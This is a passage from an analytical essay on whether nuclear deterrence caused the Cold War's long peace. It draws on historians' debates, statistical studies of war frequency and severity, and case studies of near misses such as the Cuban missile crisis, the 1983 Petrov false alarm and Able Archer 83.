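The Korean War is a useful test of these views because the two sides had unequal arsenals. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the United States had a large lead in atomic weapons, the Soviet Union had tested a single bomb, and China had none. The American lead did not prevent the invasion or stop China from sending troops against American forces that autumn. The war shows that a state without nuclear weapons will sometimes attack the forces of a state that has them, but it does not contradict Jervis, whose argument is about mutual destruction.

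Mueller thought the Korean War would have happened in much the same way without nuclear weapons. He reasoned that Stalin was willing to accept an attack on a non-communist state despite the American nuclear lead, so he would have accepted one at least as readily without the bomb. American leaders intervened because of what they had learned from the 1930s, when democracies let Japan, Italy and Germany take one country after another. Both sides then learned from the war to be careful. Soviet leaders saw that the Americans would fight hard even for a place of secondary importance, and Mueller noted that there had been "no Koreas since Korea". The Americans tried to take over the North, ended up in a damaging war with China, and lost much of their enthusiasm for such ventures.

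Soviet documents released in the 1990s complicate this account. They show that in 1949 Stalin rejected the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung's plan to invade South Korea, then agreed to an invasion early the next year. According to a Soviet record of their talks in Moscow that spring, Stalin said that the Americans seemed unwilling to interfere, and that the new Soviet bomb strengthened their reluctance. The communist victory in China also encouraged him, so the bomb was only one consideration. But if Stalin meant what he said, nuclear weapons made the war more likely.

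The Korean War might have stayed limited with or without nuclear weapons. American leaders said they held back to avoid a wider war with the Soviet Union, which would have been a good reason even if neither side had the bomb. Eisenhower believed that his nuclear threat had pushed the Chinese into serious talks in 1953. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former adviser, later re-examined the episode and concluded that the Americans had not communicated the threat very well and that Stalin's death had mattered more.

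### What the Soviet archives show

Gaddis (1998), in *The New Cold War History*, summed up what historians had learned from the partial opening of the communist archives. Stalin believed until his death that the capitalist states were too greedy to combine against him, so the Marshall Plan and NATO caught him unprepared. Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba hoping to spread Fidel Castro's revolution through Latin America, which Gaddis calls absurd. In both cases, nobody around the leader could tell him that his conclusions made no sense.

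Some of this supports Mueller's argument. If Stalin expected his enemies to fall out among themselves, he had good reason to wait rather than invade. But the argument also depends on leaders estimating the costs of war sensibly, and in 1962 Khrushchev took an enormous risk based on a fantasy. A leader who could do that might also have convinced himself that he could conquer Western Europe quickly.

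Historians have not found a Soviet decision to invade Western Europe, but this cannot settle whether nuclear weapons kept the peace. The files would look the same whether Soviet leaders never wanted to invade or wanted to but were deterred by nuclear weapons. The record is also incomplete in ways that are hard to judge. According to a review of Gaddis in The New York Review of Books, officials in former communist countries had released files selectively and for political reasons.

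Gaddis concluded that nuclear weapons had stabilised the Cold War and had probably also prolonged it. By the early 1960s, capitalism had revived, the Soviet Union and China had split, and the Soviet suppression of Hungary in 1956 had badly damaged communism's appeal. But governments measured power almost entirely in nuclear weapons, so the Soviet Union still looked formidable as it decayed. If Gaddis is right, nuclear weapons lowered the risk of war in each year but made the rivalry last longer. For example, a rivalry that lasts forty years with a 1 percent yearly chance of war has about the same total risk, 33 percent, as one that lasts twenty years with a 2 percent yearly chance.

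### The norm against nuclear use

Fear of retaliation cannot fully explain why the United States did not use the bomb when the Soviet Union had no good way to hit back. Gaddis noted that the Americans could have used it with impunity for a decade or more. Truman said it was not a military weapon, because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people, according to quotations on E-International Relations. Eisenhower publicly called it simply another weapon, but privately worried about the effect on allies who expected to be the battleground. Nuclear powers later fought long wars in Vietnam, Algeria and Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons, even when they were failing to win.

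The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes much of this restraint to a *nuclear taboo*, a shared belief that using these weapons is wrong as well as unwise. In a *Book Review Roundtable* that Gavin introduced, she argues that beliefs about nuclear weapons matter more for deterrence than the arsenals' technical details. The taboo is hard to separate from ordinary prudence. Nuclear weapons were poorly suited to fighting guerrillas, and using them would have alarmed allies and might have drawn in the Soviet Union. Eisenhower's worry about allied opinion fits both explanations, since the allies' horror was partly moral and his interest in it partly practical.

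A norm against *nuclear use* can better explain why limited wars stayed non-nuclear than why the superpowers never fought each other in a conventional war. If the norm had been absolute, it would have weakened deterrence, because a Soviet leader certain that no American president would break it could have planned a conventional attack on Western Europe without fearing nuclear retaliation.

### Rivals who kept competing

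Jervis later developed his argument into a book, *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), which predicts that rivals with secure second-strike forces will have few crises because neither can gain a useful military advantage. The general theory also implies that such rivals have little need to race for arms or compete for allies. The superpowers did not behave this way. For example, President Richard Nixon believed in the advantages of nuclear superiority, and President Ronald Reagan tried to build a defence against missiles.

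Several recent books argue that the governments had good reasons to keep competing. The review essay *Just Like Yesterday?* examines four of them, including *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press and *The Revolution that Failed* by Brendan Green, both published in 2020. These books argue that nuclear forces' ability to survive an attack varied over time and between weapons, and that better accuracy or tracking could make a secure force vulnerable again. Green uses declassified documents to show that the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations used arms control talks to protect the American lead in quality while restricting the Soviet lead in numbers. Lieber and Press argue that the small Soviet arsenal of the 1950s discouraged an American attack in peacetime, but would have given the Americans a strong motive to destroy it at once if a war had begun.

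Gavin, whose own book is among the four, adds that nuclear weapons caused some of the crises that they then helped to contain. West Berlin was 100 miles inside hostile territory, and no conventional army could have defended it. Without nuclear weapons, he argues, the United States would hardly have guaranteed the city's security, and there would probably have been no Berlin crisis in the late 1950s and early 1960s. The Cuban crisis, which was about nuclear missiles, obviously would not have happened without them either. It is therefore misleading to count the crises that ended peacefully and credit the bomb with preventing a war each time.

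All of these critics still accept that nuclear weapons made major war between nuclear states less likely. *Just Like Yesterday?* notes that this is awkward, because a theory that is wrong about arms races and crises might also be wrong about peace. Its answer is that leaders were afraid of losing control. American planners could hope for an advantage and still avoid a war in which a mistake might lead to the loss of New York. On this view, peace never depended on both sides accepting a stalemate, so the continued competition does not refute the claim that nuclear weapons helped keep the peace. But it does suggest that the balance was less secure than the word "stalemate" implies.

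### One case with many causes

The peace itself is almost no evidence of whether Mueller or his opponents were right. Suppose one historian thinks the chance of a third world war by 1991 was 60 percent without the bomb and 10 percent with it, and another thinks it was 10 percent either way. Both put the chance of peace with the bomb at 90 percent, so the peace cannot favour either view, however long it lasted.

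The superpowers avoided war with each other even before the Soviet Union could do much damage to American cities, including during the Berlin blockade, the communist coup in Czechoslovakia and the Korean War. Fear of *mutual* destruction therefore cannot have been what kept the peace in those years. The causes Mueller proposes may have been enough, or the American bomb may have deterred the Soviets while war-weariness restrained the Americans.

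The leaders' own reasoning is more direct evidence. One book studied ten Cold War statesmen, including Truman, Stalin, Khrushchev and Mao, to see whether the bomb changed how they thought about war. Almost all the contributors concluded that it did, though Mueller dissented in an epilogue, according to the description on Schweitzer Online, a bookseller's site. Together with Kennedy's conduct over Cuba, this makes it likely that the bomb made leaders more cautious. It does not show that they would have gone to war without the bomb, since they may already have had enough reason to avoid it.

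The other possible causes of the peace were all present at the same time as the bomb, and Mueller did not list all of them. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in a 2025 article summarised by India's World, attributes the peace to political accommodation between the great powers. Because no one can rerun the Cold War with a single cause removed, the superpowers' record cannot show whether nuclear weapons alone would be enough to keep the peace between new rivals with a disputed border, a recent defeat to avenge and no memory of a world war.

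A lower chance of war would not by itself prove that the bomb was worth having. Nuclear weapons made leaders slower to go to war but would have made an all-out war far more catastrophic, according to a review of the historian David Holloway's work in The Irish Times (2026). By 1960, estimates put the deaths in a nuclear exchange at 600 million, twelve times the toll of the Second World War. If a conventional third world war had been as deadly as the second, the bomb would have had to make a world war twelve times less likely to keep expected deaths the same.

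## War statistics: is the peace long enough to prove anything?

Another way to judge the long peace is to compare it with earlier centuries. Eight decades without a war between great powers suggest that something changed after 1945 if such wars used to be common, but could be chance if they were rare.

### The simplest test

According to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, counted an average of two systemic wars a century over the past five centuries. Systemic wars draw in most of the leading powers, as the First World War did. Two a century means a yearly chance of about 2 percent. If that chance never changes and each year is independent of the others, the chance of n years without a systemic war is 0.98^n. This is 39 percent for the 46 years from 1945 to 1991, and 19 percent for the 81 years from 1945 to 2026.

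A result with a one-in-five chance is only mildly surprising. Statisticians usually reject the idea that nothing has changed only if the chance is below 5 percent, and 0.98^n takes about 150 years to fall that far, a figure Braumoeller also gives. The peace would have to last until about 2095 to meet that standard.

Waiting might not settle the question either. Even if the yearly risk of war fell to 1 percent in 1945, the chance of 150 years without a war would be only 22 percent, so one would probably break out before anyone could show that the world had become safer.

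A Bayesian calculation extracts more information from the same 81 years by comparing how well two hypotheses predicted them. Suppose the old annual rate of 2 percent and a halved rate of 1 percent are considered equally likely at first. The chance of 81 quiet years is 44 percent under the halved rate and 19 percent under the old one. The probability that the rate halved is then 0.443/(0.443 + 0.195), or about 69 percent. Even if the alternative to the old rate were that systemic war had become impossible, its probability would rise only from 50 to 84 percent. Someone who is 69 percent sure that the risk has halved should still expect a 47 percent chance of such a war in the next fifty years.

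### Counting Korea

If China counts as a great power, the 81 years include one great-power war, in Korea. At the old 2 percent rate, the chance of at most one war in that time is 52 percent, so the record is unsurprising. The probability that the rate has halved drops to 53 percent, barely above the initial 50 percent.

But anyone who counts Korea, which was not a systemic war, should also count similar wars from earlier periods. Between 1815 and 1945 these include the Crimean War, France's war with Austria in 1859, Prussia's wars with Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, and the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. With the two world wars, that makes seven in 130 years, or roughly 5 percent a year. Compared with that rate, one war since 1945 looks like a real improvement.

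| Wars counted | Old yearly rate | Wars since 1945 | Chance of so few at the old rate | Probability that the rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic wars only | 2% | 0 | 19% | 69% |
| Korea added, old rate unchanged | 2% | 1 | 52% | 53% |
| All wars between great powers | 5% | 1 | 8% | 80% |

The middle row is inconsistent because it uses a loose definition after 1945 and a strict one before. The other two rows point to a decline, though neither result is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

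### Why wars come in such different sizes

Because great-power wars are so rare, other researchers have studied all wars between states. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) analyses the 95 that began between 1823 and 2003 and killed at least 1,000 people in battle. The list comes from the Correlates of War, the most widely used dataset on the subject. Clauset wanted to test the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson's claims that wars begin at random times, at a constant average rate, and that their death tolls follow a *power law*.

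In a power law, the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^−α. Clauset estimated α at 1.53 for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. The chance that a war causes at least x deaths is then proportional to x^−0.53, so raising the threshold tenfold makes wars above it only about 3.4 times rarer. The Second World War, with 16.6 million battle deaths in the data, was about 2,100 times as deadly as the median war.

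Clauset imagines human heights varying the way the sizes of wars do, with the average American still 1.7 metres tall. About 180 million Americans would then be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking along a line of them would pass thousands of tiny people in a row and might well conclude that there were no giants. A long run of fairly small wars can mislead historians in the same way. In Clauset's model, a war as deadly as the Second World War happens about once in 161 years on average, so the chance of none in 81 years is about 60 percent even if the underlying risk has not changed.

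Escalation may explain why death tolls vary so much. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) compares the deaths in each year of a war with those of the year before, using data for 1946 to 2008. Fighting was about as likely to become ten times deadlier in the next year as ten times less deadly. A few increases in a row can turn a small war into an enormous one. If a war kills 2,000 people in its first year and the annual toll then triples three times, it kills 54,000 in its fourth. Very large civil wars tended to become less deadly, but wars between states carried a persistent risk of further escalation. The finding about wars between states rests on only 97 year-to-year changes from 18 wars.

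### Clauset's test of the long peace

Clauset defined a large war as one in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen of these began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

To see whether chance could explain the drop, he kept the actual starting years of the 95 wars but gave each one a death toll drawn at random from the real list. He repeated this many times, and 62 percent of the simulated histories had a calm spell at least as long as the post-war one, with no more large wars than it had. If large wars kept starting at the post-war rate, the drop would not become statistically significant until about 100 years after 2003. Even with no large wars at all, it would take only a few decades less.

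The 62 percent figure covers a calm spell anywhere in the 181 years, but people who credit the bomb or the United Nations expected peace in one particular period. The 24 large wars average 8.5 per 64 years. If they began at random, the chance of five or fewer in a 64-year period chosen in advance would be about 15 percent. That is still not statistically significant, but it makes the peace look less ordinary than Clauset's figure does. The fairest number is probably between 15 and 62 percent, because Gaddis and others named the long peace only after noticing it.

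Clauset also tested something broader than the long peace, since most of his 95 wars were not between great powers. If the superpowers had permanently stopped fighting each other while smaller states fought as often as before, his totals might look much the same.

His finding that wars begin at random applies to the world as a whole, but pairs of countries may behave differently. Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval*, measured the gaps between conflicts within the same pair of states from 1816 to 2014. The gaps followed a power law, which means that the longer a pair has been at peace, the less likely it is to fight in the coming year. This might be because peace strengthens itself, or because pairs with little to fight about make up a growing share of those still at peace.

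### The other sceptics

Braumoeller looked beyond full-scale wars to every recorded use of force between states. The number rose after the First World War, but so did the number of countries. He divided it by the number of pairs of countries that could plausibly fight, which excludes pairs like Bolivia and Botswana, and found essentially no change in 200 years. Wars had not become less deadly either. The only improvement he found was that states began fewer conflicts after the Cold War ended, according to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019). He estimated that if states keep fighting 50 wars a century, there is a 13 percent chance of a war in the next 100 years that kills more than 1 percent of the world's population in battle.

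Braumoeller argued that only chance separates a small war from a huge one, because leaders who do not want to lose keep taking steps that seem reasonable at the time. But this treats all wars as draws from one distribution, whoever is fighting. A war between the United States and Russia could kill 80 million people in an afternoon, which a border war between Ecuador and Peru could hardly do. His 13 percent averages very different cases, so it is of little use for judging any particular rivalry.

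In a chapter of *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020), the statistician Nassim Nicholas Taleb and Pasquale Cirillo use the mathematics of extreme events to question whether the long peace proves anything. They model war deaths with a power law that has an upper limit, since a war cannot kill more people than exist. With such a distribution, the average death toll of past wars usually understates the true average, because the worst possible wars are so rare that they have probably not happened yet. The absence of massive wars since 1945 may therefore be luck. Other researchers have had trouble checking this work because Cirillo and Taleb did not publish their data.

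### Evidence of a change around 1950

Several teams have looked for a *change point*, a year when the pattern of wars shifted. They try each year, fit one distribution to the wars before it and another to the wars after it, and see which year gives the best fit. Two distributions always fit at least as well as one, so the teams must also check whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce.

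Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, looked for a change point in the same 95 wars that Clauset used and found that the most likely one was 1950. Wars after that had a lower median death toll, and fewer were extremely deadly. One reason they found a change and Clauset did not is that they modelled wars of all sizes, and 95 wars contain more information about the typical war than about the largest.

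The date when the long peace began is uncertain. The team's first analysis gave 1965, according to PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (Cunen and Hjort, 2020) gives 1950 as the best estimate and lists 1939 and 1965 as other likely years. Adding data on how often books used the word "anti-war" moved the best estimate to 1965. Cunen and Hjort admit that this requires a strong assumption, that attitudes to war changed at the same time as the number of battle deaths.

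*Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) reports changes in the pattern of battle deaths around 1910 and 1950, and also around the 1830s and 1994. *Pi-Change* (2026) uses a newer method that assumes from the start that the two world wars are likely breaks. It keeps the changes around 1910 and 1950 but drops several others. These two dates fit a new era of peace after 1950, but they fit equally well with forty unusually violent years followed by a return to normal. To tell which explanation is right, we need to know how violent the nineteenth century was.

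### Which wars to count

Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel argue in *After the Hemoclysm* that the Correlates of War dataset makes the nineteenth century look far more peaceful than it was. Its list of interstate wars leaves out most early conflicts in which Britain or France did not recognise both sides as states. The list has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and it omits the Opium Wars. It also starts just after Napoleon's defeat, so it excludes the Napoleonic Wars.

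Spagat and his co-authors instead used Project Mars, the political scientist Jason Lyall's dataset of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, including civil wars between organised armies. Up to 1950, about 1.34 of these wars began each year. At that rate, 82 would have begun in the next 61 years, but 49 did. If the rate had not changed, the chance of so few wars would have been less than 1 in 10,000.

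The evidence for a decline weakens as the wars get larger. For wars above the median of 4,178 deaths, the old rate predicts about 40, but there were 28. If the rate had not changed, the chance of so few would be about 3 percent. For the deadliest quarter, they found no good evidence of a decline. But they would probably have missed one, because even for wars above the median, their test would miss a real 30 percent drop more than half the time. Clauset's large wars are rarer still, so his failure to find a change is weak evidence that there was none. The probability of a decline also depends on the baseline. In their Bayesian analysis of wars of all sizes, it is 91 percent compared with 1800–1950, but 79 percent compared with 1900–1950, because wars were more frequent in the nineteenth century.

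### Population and the break year

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether to divide deaths by world population. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, did the calculation both ways for 570 wars, including civil wars. With raw deaths, the average probability of a decline did not exceed 37 percent for any break year he tried. With deaths per head, it passed 66 percent for a break in 1940 and stayed above that for later years, peaking at 1947.

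Clauset objects that dividing war deaths by world population assumes that more people automatically means more violence. By that logic, doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. Spagat and his co-authors compare the adjustment to a murder rate. India has many more murders than El Salvador but a much lower rate, and both facts are useful. The adjusted figure is better for estimating one person's risk of dying in battle. But the raw figure is better for judging whether rivals can avoid catastrophe, because a war that kills 10 million people is as great a failure in a world of eight billion as in a world of three billion.

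The break year matters mainly because of the Korean War, which killed between 544,000 and 718,000 people in battle according to Project Mars. Starting the peaceful period after 1950 instead of in 1945 moves Korea into the violent period and strengthens the case for a decline, as PRIO's *Lewis F Richardson* notes. Spagat and his co-authors defend the later date on historical grounds, arguing that the war taught both sides to limit their rivalry. That is plausible, but they made the argument already knowing that 1950 gave a good result.

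### The wars since 2022

None of these tests covers the latest wars. Clauset's data end in 2003 and Project Mars's in 2011. The number of conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, the most since records began in 1946 (Uppsala University's *UCDP*, 2026). Braumoeller's one encouraging finding, the drop in new conflicts after the Cold War, now looks out of date.

Most of the eight are small, since Uppsala counts any conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year. The main exception is Russia's war in Ukraine. Uppsala's researchers estimate that it killed 77,700 people on the Russian side and 14,000 on the Ukrainian side in 2025, according to OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026). That one-year total is more than three times Clauset's threshold for a large war. If this is the only large interstate war to have begun since 2003,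 there have been six in 87 years, or one every 14.5 years, which is still less than half the rate before 1940. The war does not change the great-power count, because Russia and the United States have not fought each other directly.

### Was it deterrence?

Even proof that war has declined would not show that nuclear deterrence caused the decline. The best evidence of a decline covers wars of all sizes, including civil wars, and most of these wars did not involve two nuclear powers. Under the stability-instability paradox, deterrence should even make small wars more common. Deterrence should have its clearest effect on great-power wars, but there have been too few of them to measure that effect.

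The timing does not help much either. A change in 1950 would have come too early for mutual assured destruction to explain it. A change in 1965 would fit much better, but Cunen and Hjort's data cannot reliably distinguish between the two dates. The University of York suggests United Nations peacekeeping and closer cooperation between countries as explanations for the later improvement in the 1990s, but the change-point analysis did not test either.

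These datasets also cannot show how deadly a nuclear war would be, because they include no war in which both sides had nuclear weapons and at least one used them.

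## Near misses: evidence of luck or of safeguards?

War statistics count only the wars that happened, but historians have also studied near misses. They disagree about why none of these led to nuclear war. Some think the world was lucky, while others think careful people and well-designed systems prevented it. If they did, the Cold War record is much more reassuring.

### The Cuban missile crisis

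In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. According to *The Missiles of 1962* (Katzenstein, 2025), the United States led the Soviet Union 17 to 1 in nuclear weapons, and Kennedy agreed with McNamara that the missiles in Cuba did not change the military balance. But he also knew how badly they would damage him at home. His advisers argued for days about whether to blockade the island, bomb the missile sites or invade, and never agreed. On 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade as a first step, calling it a "quarantine". He warned that any Soviet attack on the United States or Latin America would bring full retaliation against the Soviet Union. More than 100,000 American troops gathered in Florida for a possible invasion.

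Kennedy did not know that the Soviet forces in Cuba also had tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range battlefield weapons. Soviet warheads arrived on 4 October and stayed until 1 December, and American intelligence never detected them, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). American officials also believed there were 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, when there were 40,000. McNamara learned all this at a conference in Havana in 1992. He then put the chance that an invasion would have started a nuclear war at 99 percent.

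That figure is too confident. Katzenstein writes that the local Soviet commander controlled the tactical weapons for several days, but historians dispute this, and during the crisis Moscow ordered him not to use them without permission. Beloborodov, the Soviet officer in charge of the warheads, said using them would have been "the beginning of the end". Still, an invasion would have left frightened officers holding nuclear weapons, perhaps with no way to reach Moscow.

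The most dangerous day was 27 October. Two Soviet generals in Cuba, acting without Moscow's approval, ordered their forces to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane, and its pilot died. The American military chiefs assumed that Moscow had chosen to escalate. They wanted air strikes on Cuba followed by an invasion, but Kennedy overruled them.

On the same day, Captain Charles Maultsby was collecting radioactive samples near the North Pole when the northern lights made it hard to navigate by the stars. His U-2 strayed over the Soviet Union, which prompted Kennedy's remark about the so-and-so who doesn't get the word. Soviet fighters chased the plane for 300 miles before they had to refuel. Two American F-102 fighters took off from Alaska to escort Maultsby home, carrying nuclear-tipped missiles because of the raised alert. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a Chatham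 House study of near misses, cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's finding that only the pilots' discipline still controlled those weapons. Maultsby ran out of fuel and glided to safety. Khrushchev later complained to Kennedy that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber. The incident could have turned nuclear only if they had made that mistake and acted on it, or if an F-102 pilot had fired a nuclear missile.

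The best-known incident of the day involved the Soviet submarine B-59. American ships dropped loud practice depth charges to force it to surface. Washington had told Moscow about this signal, but nobody had told the submarine's captain, Valentin Savitsky. His crew was already exhausted, with temperatures of up to 65°C in the engine compartment and very little drinking water. The National Security Archive (2012) calls the deployment of nuclear torpedoes on these submarines "reckless".

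American deck logs confirm that the navy used practice charges and that B-59 surfaced that evening. Soviet planning documents provide for one nuclear torpedo on each submarine, though Lewis and colleagues say three. Savitsky's behaviour is less certain because accounts conflict. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on board, remembered Savitsky shouting, while the submarine was submerged, that the war might already have started and that he would sink the Americans even if his own crew died. In Orlov's account, Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, persuaded Savitsky to wait for orders.

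The National Security Archive (2022) published a different account, which Arkhipov gave in 1997 and which is his only public one. He said the danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when American planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the tower, blinded the officers with searchlights and fired cannon past the boat. He described only what a captain *could* have done in such a situation, and avoided the subject of the nuclear torpedo. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, was more explicit in 2012. He said that Savitsky panicked and called for a dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer was blocking the stairway down. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

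The evidence is less clear than the popular version, which the magazine Nautilus repeats, in which two officers wanted to fire and Arkhipov vetoed them. Ketov was not on board, and none of the others who confirmed the order saw the exchange on the tower. If Ketov is right, a launch still required the order to reach the torpedo officer, two other senior officers to agree, and the crew to fire. Kennedy would then have had to choose a response to a nuclear attack on American ships, with an invasion force ready.

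Katzenstein, drawing on Sagan's research, describes other alarms that began within the American forces. On 25 October a guard near Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing a fence, mistaking it for an intruder, and raised the alarm against saboteurs. At a base in Wisconsin the wrong bell rang, and pilots who thought nuclear war had begun were heading down the runway when an officer drove out to stop them. Three days later radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. Someone had run a test tape just as a satellite came over the horizon, and the centre that normally gave warning of satellites was busy with another task.

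The crisis ended on 28 October with a bargain. Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, and Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey. Because the promise about Turkey stayed secret, Americans long described the crisis as a contest of nerve in which the Soviet Union had backed down. Schelling had expected Khrushchev to be humiliated and could not understand why Kennedy's circle was so anxious.

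Kennedy put the chance of war at "between one in three and even". Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, allows that this may have been too pessimistic, but finds it sobering that a president would start a crisis while believing it. Kennedy did not know about B-59 or the tactical weapons, which should have raised his estimate, or how badly Khrushchev wanted a way out, which should have lowered it. Blanton, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be*, argues that later evidence makes the crisis look more dangerous than policymakers thought at the time, mostly because of incidents they neither knew about nor controlled.

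### False alarms and war scares, 1979 to 1995

On 9 November 1979 the American warning system reported a Soviet missile attack because someone had left an exercise tape in it. Separate radars showed no missiles, which exposed the mistake. Senator Charles Percy, who was visiting the headquarters of NORAD, which runs the system, remembered about six minutes of panic. On 3 June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm, and again the other sensors showed nothing.

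During one of these alarms, a caller told Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way. In a second call, the number was corrected to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telling Carter when he learned in a third call that no other system had detected anything. Lewis and colleagues date the calls to 1980 in one passage and 1979 in another. For a war to follow, the other sensors would have had to fail too, and Carter would have had to order a launch within minutes. Carter had little reason to hurry, because American submarines could retaliate even after a real attack.

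The Soviet system was less reliable. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, satellite data at a command centre outside Moscow indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The satellite had detected reflected sunlight. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel covering another officer's shift, had orders to pass on any such warning at once, and the leadership would have had eight to ten minutes to respond. He reported a false alarm instead, because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, the radar operators had no sign of an attack, and he distrusted the computers. He waited another 15 to 20 minutes to learn that he was right, and later called his decision a 50–50 guess.

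Others besides Petrov could have kept the alarm from leading to nuclear war, though many accounts credit him alone. His superiors might also have concluded that the alarm was false, as Lewis and colleagues note, and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, would still have had to order a launch on the basis of five unconfirmed missiles. But the false alarm came at a dangerous time, soon after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board and while Soviet intelligence was looking for signs of a Western surprise attack.

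That search, known as Operation RYAN, made Able Archer 83 more dangerous. In this exercise, held from 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO practised new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons and used a new message format, shortly after flying 19,000 American troops to Europe in radio silence. Realistic practice for a nuclear attack looks much like preparation for one, and Soviet agents had orders to watch for such preparations, so the exercise was dangerous even though no equipment failed. American officials had already dropped Reagan from it because they worried about how Moscow would see it. Soviet air forces in Eastern Europe raised their alert on 8 and 9 November.

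Historians still disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, reported that Moscow feared an attack, and British defence intelligence thought the Soviet reaction unprecedented. But Andrian Danilevich, a general on the Soviet General Staff, said nobody there had expected an imminent strike. Another general, Ivan Yesin, recalled that he knew it was an exercise but could not completely rule out an attack. A 1984 American intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of war, though Washington had a motive to reassure its allies.

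An American general, Leonard Perroots, followed his instinct not to answer the Soviet alert with an American one, and the exercise ended on schedule. War would have required Soviet leaders to become convinced that an attack was coming and then decide to strike first. In Schelling's model of mutual fear, the exercise raised the Soviet estimate of *p*, the chance of an enemy attack. But a first strike could not have destroyed the American submarines, so the threshold for striking first was high.

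The last of these scares came after the Cold War, on 25 January 1995, when Norwegian scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia a month earlier, but the message probably never reached the radar crews, who thought the rocket looked like a missile from an American submarine. President Boris Yeltsin received the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch and conferred with his top general for several minutes, until the rocket's path showed that it would land outside Russia. The radars worked, but their crews misidentified what they had detected, though Katzenstein blames a malfunction. To start a war, Yeltsin would have had to respond to a single rocket before its path was clear, when relations with the United States were fairly good.

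### Luck, control and prudence

Lewis and colleagues examined 13 cases from 1962 to 2002 and concluded that the world had been lucky. They argue that individuals, often disobeying the rules, prevented disaster several times. Petrov fits this description, as does Gervase Cowell, a British intelligence officer in Moscow. In November 1962 Cowell received the agreed signal of an imminent Soviet attack, two phone calls a minute apart with three short breaths in each. He guessed correctly that the Soviets had caught the spy who was supposed to send it, and he did not tell London. The other cases fit less well. In 1979 and 1980 the backup sensors worked as designed. Arkhipov broke no rule by calming his captain, and Yeltsin seems to have followed procedure.

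Sagan's case for pessimism holds even if everyone follows orders. He compared two theories of how organisations handle dangerous technology. *High reliability theory* holds that good design, training and backups can make it safe. *Normal accident theory*, developed by the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts quickly affect one another, because nobody can foresee every interaction. Sagan found evidence for both, but favoured the second because military organisations resisted learning from their mistakes. The bear incident illustrates normal accident theory, since an alarm meant to protect nuclear weapons from saboteurs almost launched aircraft for a nuclear war.

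The French strategist Bruno Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and rejected the idea that luck had prevented a catastrophe. He found that, with few exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons had been careful, and that even the worst incidents had not come very close to nuclear war.

The false alarms mostly support Tertrais. People who received a warning looked for confirmation before acting, and this was not just luck. But a system that automated both warning and launch might remove that check. The Cuban crisis supports him less. Kennedy and Khrushchev both became cautious, but they could not restrain a pilot over Alaska or a submarine captain who had lost contact with Moscow.

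How close an event came to nuclear war is a separate question from how well anyone controlled it. In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, Pelopidas (2017) focuses on control and why governments overestimate how much they have. The 1979 alarm was frightening but fairly controllable, because NORAD could check other sensors. During the incident on the submarine B-59, neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev knew what was happening, so their prudence cannot explain why it ended well, even if Savitsky was never close to firing.

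Leaders sometimes lacked control because a subordinate had other plans. General Curtis LeMay, who ran the US Strategic Air Command, told a government adviser that he would attack first if he learned Soviet forces were massing for war. When the adviser objected that this was not American policy, LeMay replied, "It's my policy," according to Bennett's *Historical Case Study*.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as luck. Arkhipov's presence was luck from Kennedy's point of view, but a Soviet admiral might have credited training and the rule that several officers had to agree. The more important disagreement is about whether the same protection would work again. It would if it came from a rule or a well-tested machine, but perhaps not if it depended on who happened to be on duty.

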